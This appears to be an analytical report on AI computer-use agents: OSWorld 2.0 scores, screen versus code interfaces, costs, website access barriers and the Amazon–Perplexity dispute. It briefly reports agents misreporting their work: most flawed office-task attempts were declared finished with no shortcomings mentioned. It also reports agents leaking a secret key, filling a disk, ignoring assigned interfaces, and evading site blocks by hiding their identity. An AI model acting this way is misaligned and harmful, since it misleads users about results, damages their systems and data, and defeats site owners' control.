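OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0. This should be compared with the earlier partial score of 54.8 per cent, not with June's 20.6 per cent completion rate. The comparison is still inexact, because OpenAI used an August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. The results table gives no binary completion rate, so it doesn't show whether agents now finish most of these workflows.

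The two measures are easy to confuse because trackers use different ones. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, charts binary completion and describes scores as low even for frontier models. Steel, which keeps a public list of results, ranks agents by partial score. The official list is of little help with newer models because, as of 3 September, it had not changed since 25 June, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

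The table below uses Steel's figures from late November. The last column shows each agent's average score on the tasks it did not complete, calculated as before.

| Agent | Who ran the test | Partial score | Binary completion | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 49% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 51% |
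| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given | Unknown |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |

Developers ran many of these tests on their own products under varying conditions, but the conditions seem to have had only a modest effect. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6 per cent in Anthropic's run, 70.2 on the offline tasks and 68.3 in a run by Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark with a grant (Snorkel AI, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's three results ranged from 62.6 to 65.7. Differences of about three points can't explain a rise of 13 points or more since June, although the August release also changed some tasks and grading.

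Agents are getting further through tasks, but they still seldom finish them. On unmodified tasks, the best binary rate on the list is 32.0 per cent, so even that agent gets something wrong in about two out of three workflows. How much this matters depends on the job. An accounts department may send back an expense claim over one wrong field, whereas a video with one clumsy transition is still usable. Partial and binary scores can also rank agents differently. Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but completes fewer tasks.

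Steel has no OSWorld 2.0 results for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better computer use, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improved vision, so the best current agents may well do better than the scores in the table.

Models have improved faster at finding elements on a screen, known as grounding, than at completing whole workflows. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a described element in a screenshot of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra missed about two-thirds fewer targets. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whole workflows, Astra's partial score was 72.6 per cent against Sol's 65.7, so it lost about a fifth fewer points. If missed targets had caused most of Sol's lost points,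 Astra would probably have gained more. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ in many ways and an agent can often retry a missed click.

Several of Astra's other changes address the weaknesses that XLANG Lab found. According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of the original request, while Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones. It also asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. In OpenAI's Codex harness, it can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, which might have preserved the details missing from the expense claim. OpenAI is describing its own product, however, and the overall score does not show how much each change contributed.

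OpenAI evidently still sees work to do on computer use. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes its project with Ironclad, which makes software for managing contracts. The project aims to train models to understand a company's business rules, carry out workflows with many steps and verify that the result meets the original requirements, all of which a clerk handling purchase orders must also be able to do.

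Agents have also become faster and cheaper at using screens designed for people. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median for a skilled person on the full set is about 96 minutes. The cost per task fell from about $72 for Opus 4.8 in June to the $7.39 that Aggarwal and colleagues later measured for Astra.

Neither of the benchmark's two main scores fully measures the harm an agent may do during a task. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but also published a secret access key with it. Another agent, on a computer with about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI reports scores of 2.4 per cent for Astra and 22.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal safety test of computer use, where lower is better.

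The evidence on how well the newest models do visual and spatial work is mostly demonstrations. *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* (郑, 2026) describes one in which GPT-6.2 Astra modelled a car chassis in 3D, wrote a Python program to calculate how the tyres and suspension would behave on a mountain road, and animated the result in Blender, a 3D graphics program. This is far more ambitious than the FreeCAD bracket, but the model did the calculations in code, without needing the screen. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads a ranking in which people compare interactive 3D scenes made by different models. 郑 points out that such ratings do not establish that a simulation is physically correct. The bracket, too, had looked right despite being flawed.

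## Do agents do better with an interface made for programs?

The most direct test of how much a screen holds agents back is to give them the same work through another interface. An early sign that the interface could matter came in 2024, when a group at Princeton University released SWE-agent, a harness in which a language model fixes reported bugs in real software projects. An ordinary command line suits experienced programmers, but it can give a model too much output, and it accepts broken edits without warning. SWE-agent instead gave the model a few commands designed for it. One showed a limited stretch of a file at a time, another kept search results short, and the editing command rejected changes that broke the program's syntax. The same model fixed more bugs with these commands than with the plain command line.

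SWE-agent compared one text interface with another, so it did not test whether agents would do better without a screen. Later experiments have tested that, and their results seem to conflict. Agents using the screen scored 11 points higher than agents using commands on one set of desktop tasks, but agents using code scored 17 points higher than agents using the screen on a set of PowerPoint tasks. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the commands could do, how capable the models were and which tasks the researchers chose.

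### Missing commands

Zhou and colleagues compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs, including the audio editor Audacity and the diagram editor draw.io. They rewrote each instruction to describe only the desired result. Both kinds of agent started from the same files and had to pass the same automatic checks. The screen agents could only click, drag, type and scroll. The command-line agents had a library of ready-made commands for each program, but they were not allowed to write their own scripts or edit the output files directly.

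The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks, while the best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2 per cent. The gap was much wider when the same model used both interfaces. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed 24.3 per cent on the command line, compared with 59.1 and 55.9 per cent respectively on the screen.

One Audacity task required adding four chapter labels to an audiobook. Every screen agent added them, and every command-line agent failed because the commands could not reliably save labels in the project file. The results were reversed in a draw.io task that required a four-page diagram of a software system. The command-line agents created pages, boxes and connectors directly, while the screen agents ran out of steps after drawing part of the diagram.

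Zhou and colleagues read 80 of GPT-5.5's failures on the command line and attributed 93.8 per cent of them to missing or faulty commands. They also read 80 of GPT-5.4's failures on the screen. In 61.3 per cent of these, the agent carried out the procedure wrongly, for instance by skipping a confirmation, and in the rest it could not find the right menu or control. On 176 tasks, telling the agent which menus to use raised success only from 59.7 to 60.2 per cent, although it cut the average time by a fifth.

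To estimate how much the missing commands mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare the command library with the grading checks. The original commands could satisfy 37.6 per cent of the checks. GPT-5.5 then repaired commands and added new ones until the library could satisfy every check. With the new library, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2 to 69.3 per cent, ten percentage points above the best screen agent's.

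The 69.3 per cent is an upper bound on what a better library would do for this agent. The repairs targeted the checks that decided the score, so they filled every gap that mattered on these tasks. A developer who writes commands in advance cannot foresee everything users will ask for, so the repaired library would probably have gaps on new tasks.

Even with the repaired library, which had a suitable command for every check, the agent failed 30.7 per cent of the tasks, presumably because it chose or combined the commands badly. Its success rate stayed at 35.3 per cent on browser tasks, against 88.2 per cent for the best screen agent, and fell slightly on spreadsheets. The model also made a large difference, since GPT-5.5 had scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the original commands.

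An agent that can write its own scripts depends less on a ready-made library. *OpenComputer* allowed scripts in its comparison on 343 desktop tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 67.2 per cent with commands and scripts and 73.0 per cent using the screen. Under Zhou and colleagues' stricter rules, the same model scored 25.2 per cent with commands and 49.1 per cent using the screen. Their tasks also came from the *OpenComputer* collection, but the two selections differ, so the comparison is only a rough indication that scripts can make up for missing commands.

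Agents do not always do better by writing code than by using the screen. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 editing tasks across 12 PowerPoint presentations. Claude Opus 4.5 fully completed 62 per cent of the tasks by writing code and 45 per cent through the screen, while people completed 80 per cent. Code did better than the screen on easy tasks (80 per cent against 56 per cent) but worse on hard ones (30 per cent against 35 per cent).

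The code agent struggled with features that programming libraries for slides cover poorly, such as changing the theme of a whole presentation or inserting SmartArt, PowerPoint's ready-made diagrams. The screen agent's five-point lead on hard tasks is uncertain, because there were only 30 such tasks and the lead amounts to one or two of them. The code agent still earned more partial credit on hard tasks, 61 per cent against 48. The screen agent would probably have completed more of them without its limit of 30 steps, since it used 25.5 on average.

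### Eighty-three functions or one

Coverage matters just as much in business software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks. The tasks came from ServiceNow, which handles IT requests; GitLab, which manages code; and ERPNext, which handles a firm's accounts and stock. Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow. A browser agent used the same pages as an employee, reading them through screenshots and the accessibility tree. A tool agent could only call the functions in an existing MCP server for the platform. A terminal agent wrote its own code to call the platform's API.

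Across four models, the tool agents completed 33 to 39 per cent of the tasks, the browser agents 69 to 80 per cent and the terminal agents 73 to 79 per cent. With three of the models, the browser and terminal agents scored within about a point of each other. With the fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the terminal agent completed 77.5 per cent of the tasks and the browser agent 68.9 per cent.

In one task, the agents had to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue. The tool agent found the iPad but had no function for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket. The browser agent reached the right page, then got lost in its embedded frames. The terminal agent made formatting mistakes and called several wrong addresses, but it corrected itself and placed the order for about a tenth of what the browser agent spent.

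The tool agents did better with a few general functions than with many narrow ones. On ServiceNow they had 83 functions, mostly narrow, and completed 11.5 to 18.5 per cent of the tasks. On ERPNext they had only seven, but these could create, read, change or delete any kind of record, and the agents completed about 56 to 69 per cent. When Bechard and colleagues gave an agent a single function that could send any request to the API, the agent closed nearly all of the gap with the terminal agent.

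Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, objects that terminal agents in such comparisons may have access to different operations and documentation, as well as a different interface. The last test, with the single function, suggests that access to the operations did account for most of the terminal agent's lead, and the terminal itself for little. It also shows how an agent can do less through an interface made for programs than through a web page, if the designer includes only the actions that seem useful in advance.

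The comparisons look more consistent when sorted by what the agent used instead of the screen. Each row of the table compares the same model using the screen and using the alternative.

| Tasks | Model | Replacement for the screen | With the screen | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 desktop tasks | GPT-5.4 | Ready-made commands only | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| 440 desktop tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Ready-made commands only | 55.9% | 24.3% |
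| 343 desktop tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands and own scripts | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| 729 company tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Own code and full API | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| 729 company tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own code and full API | 68.9% | 77.5% |
| 120 PowerPoint tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Own code and slide library | 45% | 62% |

Agents restricted to ready-made commands did far worse than they did using the screen, but those that could write their own code came close to their screen scores or beat them. The harness changed along with the interface in some of these rows, so the exact margins are less informative than the overall pattern.

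### Better models lose less on the screen

Code has its clearest advantage in the PowerPoint test, which used Opus 4.5, the oldest model in the table. Several other results suggest that such gaps depend partly on how well a model uses screens.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, ran models on 361 of the original OSWorld tasks, first with the screen alone and then with 158 added functions they could choose to call. With a limit of 50 steps, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 rose from 12.8 to 25.2 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.3 to 27.2. Claude 4 Sonnet, already much better with screens, rose only from 40.1 to 43.3. The functions seem to have helped most where a model could reason well but clicked badly. The open model Qwen2.5-VL also handled screens poorly, but it used the functions badly too and gained less than a percentage point.

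The gains for o3 and Gemini may be somewhat inflated. Jia and colleagues made some of the functions by having o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks, then packaging the code that worked. Reviewers removed functions that fitted only one task, but the remaining set still covered these tasks unusually well.

By 2026, leading models gained little from having program commands as well as the screen. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 244 OSWorld tasks with the screen alone and with the screen plus commands for each program. The commands raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 66.8 to 68.0 per cent, or three more tasks, and Kimi K2.5's from 53.7 to 54.5 per cent. The largest gain among models without further training was 3.3 points, for Seed2.1 Pro.

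Aggarwal and Welleck have tracked the same trend in programming. In their *Programming with Pixels* (2025), agents using a code editor with only a mouse and keyboard scored at most 10.2 per cent on average. In November 2026, they wrote that the gap between agents using only the screen and those with help from an API had narrowed with successive generations of Claude. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 comparison by the company NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs. They give each of these two findings one sentence and no figures, so the size of the change is unclear, but it fits their own results on embodied tasks.

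Much stronger evidence comes from office work. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents could only view screenshots, click and press keys. The rules barred them from reading the spreadsheets from the page's code, which would not have worked anyway because Office draws much of its interface as a picture. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98 per cent.

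Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same files and instructions with no browser, only tools for running code and viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. At 98 per cent there was little room to improve, so these tasks cannot show how much code would help with harder work. They do show that a screen built for people no longer stops the best agents from doing ordinary office jobs. Opus 4.5 had averaged 57 per cent in partial credit on the PowerPoint tasks through the screen. The two task sets and their marking differ, but those differences alone probably don't explain a gap of about 40 points.

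Nearly all the points the leading agents still lost came from misreading the screen. Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Two tasks that required following a drawn line accounted for all of Opus's lost points and more than 90 per cent of Astra's. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100 per cent and Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

Across the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely, misreadings caused between 48 and 100 per cent of the lost points. Trying again often didn't help, as four of the models had 29 to 54 per cent of their losses on items they got wrong every time. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no shortcomings.

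A misread number supports both sides of the argument, because the agent could have avoided the error either with better vision or by opening the file with code instead of reading it from an image. The small remaining gap may matter more than its size suggests to an accountant who relies on the result, because a wrong figure in a finished spreadsheet is hard to spot.

### Which tasks count

The largest gaps in favour of commands come from phones. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents operate Android phones entirely by text, without screenshots, through a developer tool called the Android Debug Bridge. On AndroidWorld, an existing set of 116 phone tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 71.8 per cent this way, compared with 69.3 per cent for the best screen agent that the researchers ran themselves. On 117 harder tasks from MobileWorld, Claude completed 51.9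 per cent and the screen agent 43.2 per cent.

That comparison varied the model as well as the interface. The screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, two of them trained specially for phones, while Opus 4.7 was among the strongest models available. Opus was not tested using the phone's screen. A cheaper model on the command line, MiniMax M2.7, completed only 55.2 per cent of the AndroidWorld tasks, fewer than any of the three screen agents.

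Gu and colleagues added 45 kinds of task that they thought existing tests had neglected, such as deleting every installation file in the downloads folder or answering "did anyone text me during my meetings yesterday?" The command-line agents completed 60.7 to 68.9 per cent of these tasks, while the screen agents completed 22.2 to 33.3 per cent. No screen agent completed more than 11 per cent of the tasks that combined information from several apps.

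The researchers picked these tasks because they are awkward to do on a phone screen, so the gap does not show how agents would compare on a typical day's requests. It does show that some sensible requests are very awkward on a touchscreen. Gu and colleagues also fairly criticize the older tests, which people wrote for screen agents and which therefore left out anything that would take hundreds of taps.

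Commands also have limits on a phone. The researchers worked out solutions in advance and found that commands could complete 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks. The other 13 included copying out a receipt from a photograph, drawing freehand and taking a picture. Some of the tools they built for MobileWorld could also query the databases behind the apps' online services. A phone's owner does not have that access, and no shop or chat company would give it to a customer's agent.

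Every comparison depends on such choices to some degree. *OpenComputer* kept only 14 of its 33 programs, dropping those that a terminal suits badly, and the screen agent still did better. In the PowerPoint study, a screen agent explored the presentations and proposed the candidate tasks, which probably favoured things that are easy to find in the menus. Bechard and colleagues adapted most of their tasks from tests for browser agents, so the tasks did not obviously favour their terminal agent. But most of those tasks need only a few API calls on one platform. None of these studies can show which interface is better for longer jobs that move between several programs.

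### Giving the agent both

If each interface can do things that the other cannot, an agent with both should beat an agent with only one. On ServiceNow's 330 tasks, Bechard and colleagues found 55 that only their terminal agent solved and 51 that only their browser agent solved. Choosing the right agent for every task would have raised success to 89.1 per cent, more than 15 percentage points above either agent alone. Part of that gain is luck, since two runs of the same agent would also succeed on somewhat different tasks.

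Some of the difference in results comes from the interfaces themselves. ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user, which takes two clicks in a browser. The terminal agent failed every task of this kind. It found what looked like the right address and got a reply reporting success, but nothing changed, because the browser keeps the necessary information in its cookies.

Agents given both interfaces often chose badly between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1 per cent of the ServiceNow tasks with both, slightly less than with the terminal alone, and cost almost four times as much. It made 82 per cent of its calls to the browser, although it was instructed to prefer the terminal for data. Filtering a list could take it 30 to 50 browser actions, while the terminal agent needed only a few requests. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 chose better and completed 83.0 per cent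 of the tasks with both interfaces, compared with 79.1 per cent with the terminal alone and 77.6 per cent with the browser alone.

Training can teach a model when to click and when to use commands. Shi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 4,900 successful runs that mixed the two. Before training, the model scored 21.7 per cent on the 244 OSWorld tasks with the screen alone and 24.6 per cent with commands as well. After training, those scores were 23.4 and 40.2 per cent. The model had barely improved at using the screen alone, so nearly all of the gain came from learning when and how to use commands.

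The untrained model had the same commands and hardly benefited from them, so a better interface does not always help agents much by itself. On phones, by contrast, Gu and colleagues found that general-purpose tools for searching files and databases clearly helped weaker models but gave stronger ones no consistent benefit. The lesson of SWE-agent, that a model needs commands designed for it, may therefore apply less to today's strongest models, which can often manage with a plain command line.

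### What the screen costs

Using code has a much clearer advantage in cost than in success rate. The table shows the average cost per attempt in the two studies that reported costs both with and without code.

| Tasks | Model | Browser | Code or terminal | Browser cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 | 2.0 |
| Office work | Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 | 3.1 |
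| Company software | GPT-5.4 | $0.43 | $0.19 | 2.3 |
| Company software | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.97 | $1.22 | 3.3 |
| Company software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.29 | $0.56 | 5.9 |
| Company software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.69 | $0.09 | 7.7 |

A browser agent costs more because it reads a new screenshot or page description at almost every step. The cost gap seems to widen on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis also built 25 banking tasks, with a median of ten source files per task and a limit of at least 350 turns each. On these tasks, using code cost about 80 per cent less than using the browser for GPT-6.1 Terra and about 90 per cent less for GPT-6 Luna.

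With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Bechard and colleagues' tool agent cost slightly less per attempt than their terminal agent ($0.51 versus $0.56), but it succeeded less than half as often, so it cost more per completed task. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.55 per completed task for the tool agent, $0.77 for the terminal agent and $4.56 for the browser agent. These figures exclude the cost of finding and repairing failed attempts, which would add the most to the tool agent's cost.

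The harness can affect the cost of running an agent more than the interface does. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) tested one programming job with seven harnesses and five models. The agent had to find a reported issue, change a file, submit the change for review and count the files in a folder. Some runs used GitHub's MCP server, which has 44 functions, and others used ordinary commands.

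In 13 matched pairs of runs, the MCP run cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the command-line run. MCP was therefore sometimes cheaper, even though the harness has to resend the descriptions of all the functions with every request. The two harnesses that did not support MCP were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, even when Alier Forment and colleagues compared only command-line runs with no MCP server attached. With one small model, the cost of the same completed job varied by a factor of 139 between harnesses.

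A single job can't establish a typical price for either interface, but these figures are a good reason to distrust any cost comparison that changes the harness along with the interface. Alier Forment and colleagues also found that agents often ignored the interface they were supposed to use, so a study has to check which tools an agent actually called. Bechard and colleagues built all their agents with the same software kit, which makes it more likely that the browser caused their cost gap.

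### How much time commands save

Commands also usually saved time, even where they lowered success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the best screen agent averaged 456 seconds per task, and the best command-line agent averaged 188, or 163 with the repaired library. In *OpenComputer*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more than four times as fast without the screen. These averages include failed attempts, so part of the saving may come from agents giving up early.

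Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only tasks that a model solved both with and without commands. On those tasks, every model needed fewer steps with commands, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.6. Across all 244 tasks, though, GPT-5.5's average rose from 14.7 steps without commands to 19.0 with them. The extra steps must have come mostly from tasks that it failed in at least one set-up, so having commands can also lengthen an unsuccessful attempt.

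On phones, the number of steps that agents saved by using the command line depended on the task. On tasks chosen to suit the command line, Gu and colleagues' command-line agents averaged 10.7 steps, against 18.6 for the screen agents. On AndroidWorld, Opus 4.7 needed 15.2 steps using commands, and the best screen agent the researchers ran needed 15.5. The prepared command-line solutions averaged 3.7 steps. Opus probably spent many of its extra steps finding out where each app kept its data, and clearer documentation could shorten that search.

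## What stops agents on live websites?

Researchers who compare agents that use screens with agents that use commands give each agent a working program and permission to use it. A live website guarantees neither. An online shop may block the agent, change its page layout overnight, or require a code sent only to the customer's phone.

### What a copy of a website leaves out

Research groups often test web agents on self-hosted copies of websites. WebArena, a widely used test, has its own shop and code-hosting site, and *OSWorld 2.0* also runs its own web services. Every run on a copy starts in the same state, so different agents face the same task, and researchers can test them without placing real orders.

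A copy of a website usually has no bot detection, no ads that change between visits, no bank that questions a payment and no real account that the site's owner might close. A high score on a copy therefore shows how well an agent operates pages once it has access to them.

Tests on live sites have a different weakness, because a single success rate counts both blocked attempts and the agent's own mistakes as failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 100 tasks. Sites block it on 30, it makes a mistake on 14, and it finishes 56. Its success rate is 56 per cent overall and 80 per cent on the tasks where sites let it in. Eliminating its mistakes would add 14 finished tasks, while removing the blocks would add about 24 if the agent did equally well on the sites that now block it.

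If the researchers excluded the sites that blocked agents, they would report a score of 80 per cent. XLANG Lab did something similar when it replaced heavily protected sites in the original OSWorld. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a customer who has already ordered from a shop that blocks agents can't switch to one that allows them.

Some failures come from the agent's browsing tool rather than from the site or the model. WordLift's *Can AI Agents Actually Use Your Website?* describes tests in which several AI products had a "browser" mode that behaved more like a text downloader. These modes did not run JavaScript, the code that makes a page interactive, or keep cookies, the small records a site uses to remember a log-in or a shopping basket. They also could not send the type of request that usually submits a form.

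A product with these limits could not check out at most online shops, even if their buttons were clearly labelled. WordLift sells services for making websites readable to AI, so it has an interest in finding problems, but this problem is in the harness, so changing the website would not fix it.

### Buttons without names

Even after a capable agent gains access to a site, it can misread the page. Developers often build a button from a generic page element, using styling and code to make it look and act like one. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for developers, explains that the agent finds no stated purpose for this element in the DOM, and that in the screenshot it sees what looks like a button but can't tell what pressing it will do. Current agents reduce the problem by matching the list of elements in the code against the screenshot. Developers can remove it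 by using a real button element with a clear name, which the browser copies into the accessibility tree.

A cookie pop-up may cover the button an agent needs, and closing it usually means accepting or refusing tracking on the user's behalf. An agent that always clicks "Accept all" gets past the pop-up quickly but may agree to tracking its user would have refused. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) examines how agents handle this choice on pages full of advertising, and whether they protect payment details and avoid unwanted sign-ups.

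Other pages put information in pictures. If a restaurant posts its menu as a photograph, an agent that reads only the page's text can't read it unless someone has written a description of the image. An agent that sees screenshots often can, so better vision shrinks this barrier, though it may not remove it. *Machine-Readable Ads* reports that agents choosing between offers favoured clearly marked facts, such as price or location, over visual or emotional cues. A discount shown only in a decorative banner might therefore influence an agent less than the same discount in plain text.

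Agents can also miss information written specially for machines. WordLift placed product details in JSON-LD, structured data that many sites embed for search engines. This data sits inside a script element, and several of the AI products deleted every script before passing the page to the model, so the model never received the details.

Live pages also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Cloudflare employees Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes an agent adding an entry to a to-do list. The agent has to guess which button means "Add" and click it, with no guarantee that the page hasn't changed since it last looked. *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* (Jones, 2026) adds that an agent can misread a page after its own action has changed it. Both articles promote interfaces for agents, and neither reports how often these mistakes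 happen.

One commercial study suggests that agents no longer have much trouble simply reading websites. The newsletter Growth Memo, working with the founder of the company Siteline, examined how agents gather information from the websites of firms that sell to other businesses. It concluded that most of the sites were ready for agents, but found one critical breaking point. The agents searched, fetched pages and extracted facts, so a site could pass this test and still have a checkout that agents cannot use.

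### Why accessibility repairs help agents

A blind person with a screen reader and an agent reading the accessibility tree depend on the same declarations in a page's code. If a form field has no label, neither can tell from the tree whether it is for the billing or delivery postcode. If a button has an icon but no name, both learn only that a button exists. Captions written for deaf viewers also let a text-reading agent read what is said in a video.

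Holwerda (2026), in *The web is being made accessible for AI, not people*, quotes the writer Frank Elavsky, who says blind and low-vision people have spent decades asking for concise, structured text, "largely in vain". Developers are now offering much the same thing to AI systems.

Flaws of this kind remain very common. Each year WebAIM, an organisation that studies web accessibility, runs an automated check of a million leading home pages against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard. Ott reports that the check found at least one failure on 97.8 per cent of the pages in 2019, 94.8 per cent in 2025 and 95.9 per cent in 2026. Six types of error account for 96 per cent of all failures. Gustafson, in *The WebAIM Million*, lists poor contrast, missing labels, empty buttons and missing image descriptions among the persistent errors.

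These flaws affect agents differently depending on how they read the page. Pale grey text on a white background is hard for many people to read and could also trouble an agent that uses screenshots, but an agent that reads the code gets ordinary text. A missing label causes more trouble for the agent that reads the code, because one with good vision may work out the field's purpose from the words printed beside it.

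So the 95.9 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many sites stop agents. A single faint caption is enough for a page to count as flawed, and the survey covers home pages, where people seldom fill in long forms. WebAIM explains that software can detect only some accessibility problems, so the true share of flawed pages is probably higher, but many of those problems may not matter to an agent.

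The average number of errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*. The average page also grew by 22.5 per cent, to 1,437 elements, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. These figures imply that errors fell from about 4.3 to 3.9 per hundred elements, but the average page still had more errors and more for an agent to read.

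The survey also suggests that agents' recent progress owes little to improvements in web accessibility. The share of flawed home pages fell by less than two points in seven years, while agents went from failing most of the original OSWorld tasks to finishing nearly all of them in about two years. The comparison is loose, because those tasks are mostly on the desktop.

Gao's repairs to faulty declarations showed that better code would help agents further. Unlike most changes made for agents, these repairs would also help people who use screen readers, even on shopping sites that agents never use.

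### What owners protect by keeping agents out

Access barriers have different purposes, and a site owner cannot always remove one alone.

| Barrier | What it protects | Who can let an agent through |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Sign-up forms, ticket sales and comment pages, against mass automated use | The site owner |
| Bot detection | Servers, content and accounts, against overload, bulk copying and password guessing | The site owner, or a security company acting for it |
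| Log-in | A customer's private data and orders | The customer, within the owner's rules |
| Identity check, such as a code sent to a phone | Money and accounts, after a thief has obtained a password | The account holder, and sometimes a bank |
| Terms of use | The owner's business and legal position | The site owner |

Bandara and colleagues trace many of these barriers to website designers' assumption that a visitor would be one person, reading at human speed for personal use, who would answer for their own conduct. A CAPTCHA builds on this assumption by requiring visitors to show a human ability before they can enter.

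An agent running a single errand fits most of that description. It acts for one person and can work at a modest pace, though it is less clear who is responsible for its mistakes. Bandara and colleagues argue that such an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, and that site owners should limit how fast agents send requests instead of blocking all agents.

The argument is strongest for public pages, where an agent reads what its user could have read anyway. It is weaker when the site's owner can't distinguish a shopper's agent from a program copying the catalogue for a competitor. It also applies poorly to identity checks. A bank sends a code to a customer's phone to confirm that the customer is present, and an agent that could enter the code without the customer's knowledge would undermine the check. An agent that stops there and asks its user to approve the payment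 is working correctly, even if a benchmark would count the task as unfinished.

### How much of the traffic is automated?

Owners also block automated visitors because there are so many of them. Growth Memo states that bots now make more visits to the web than people do. This doesn't mean that most customers now send agents, because bots also include search engines, price trackers, programs that check whether a site is working, and attackers. A single question to an AI assistant may also lead it to fetch many pages where a person would have opened two or three.

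Cloudflare can observe much of this traffic, since its network carries more than 16 per cent of global internet traffic, according to Bandara and colleagues. Galilee and colleagues report that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since the bots' last visit, which they call a sign of "a web built for humans being visited by something else". But they don't give the total number of requests, so the wasted share could be large or small.

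Measurements like these have other limits. A security company has to infer which visitors are automated, and it counts a bot as a person if it can't tell the difference. Cloudflare sells tools both for blocking bots and for admitting them, so it benefits when website owners see automated traffic as something they must manage.

Publishers worry more about lost income. Bandara and colleagues collect estimates that about 60 per cent of Google searches end without a click, rising to 93 per cent in AI search modes. The share of searchers who click the top result has fallen from 27 to 11 per cent, and some publishers report losing 70 to 80 per cent of their search traffic. These figures cover people who read an AI-written answer instead of the original page, so they are weak evidence about agents that book tables or buy shoes. But a publisher that has lost most of its readers may not distinguish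 between the two uses of AI.

Other website owners have reasons to welcome agents. Galilee and colleagues expect a company that sells developer tools to want agents to find and recommend its products, while a publisher might admit only agents that pay. They warn that an owner who blocks an agent may be blocking a customer, a risk Amazon has accepted by choosing to block agents.

### Amazon against Perplexity

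In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a US appeals court opinion, describes how the Assistant shops on Amazon. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, like Google Chrome. When the customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next steps.

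Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. A developer therefore had a reason not to identify its agent for as long as the store intended to block every agent that was identified.

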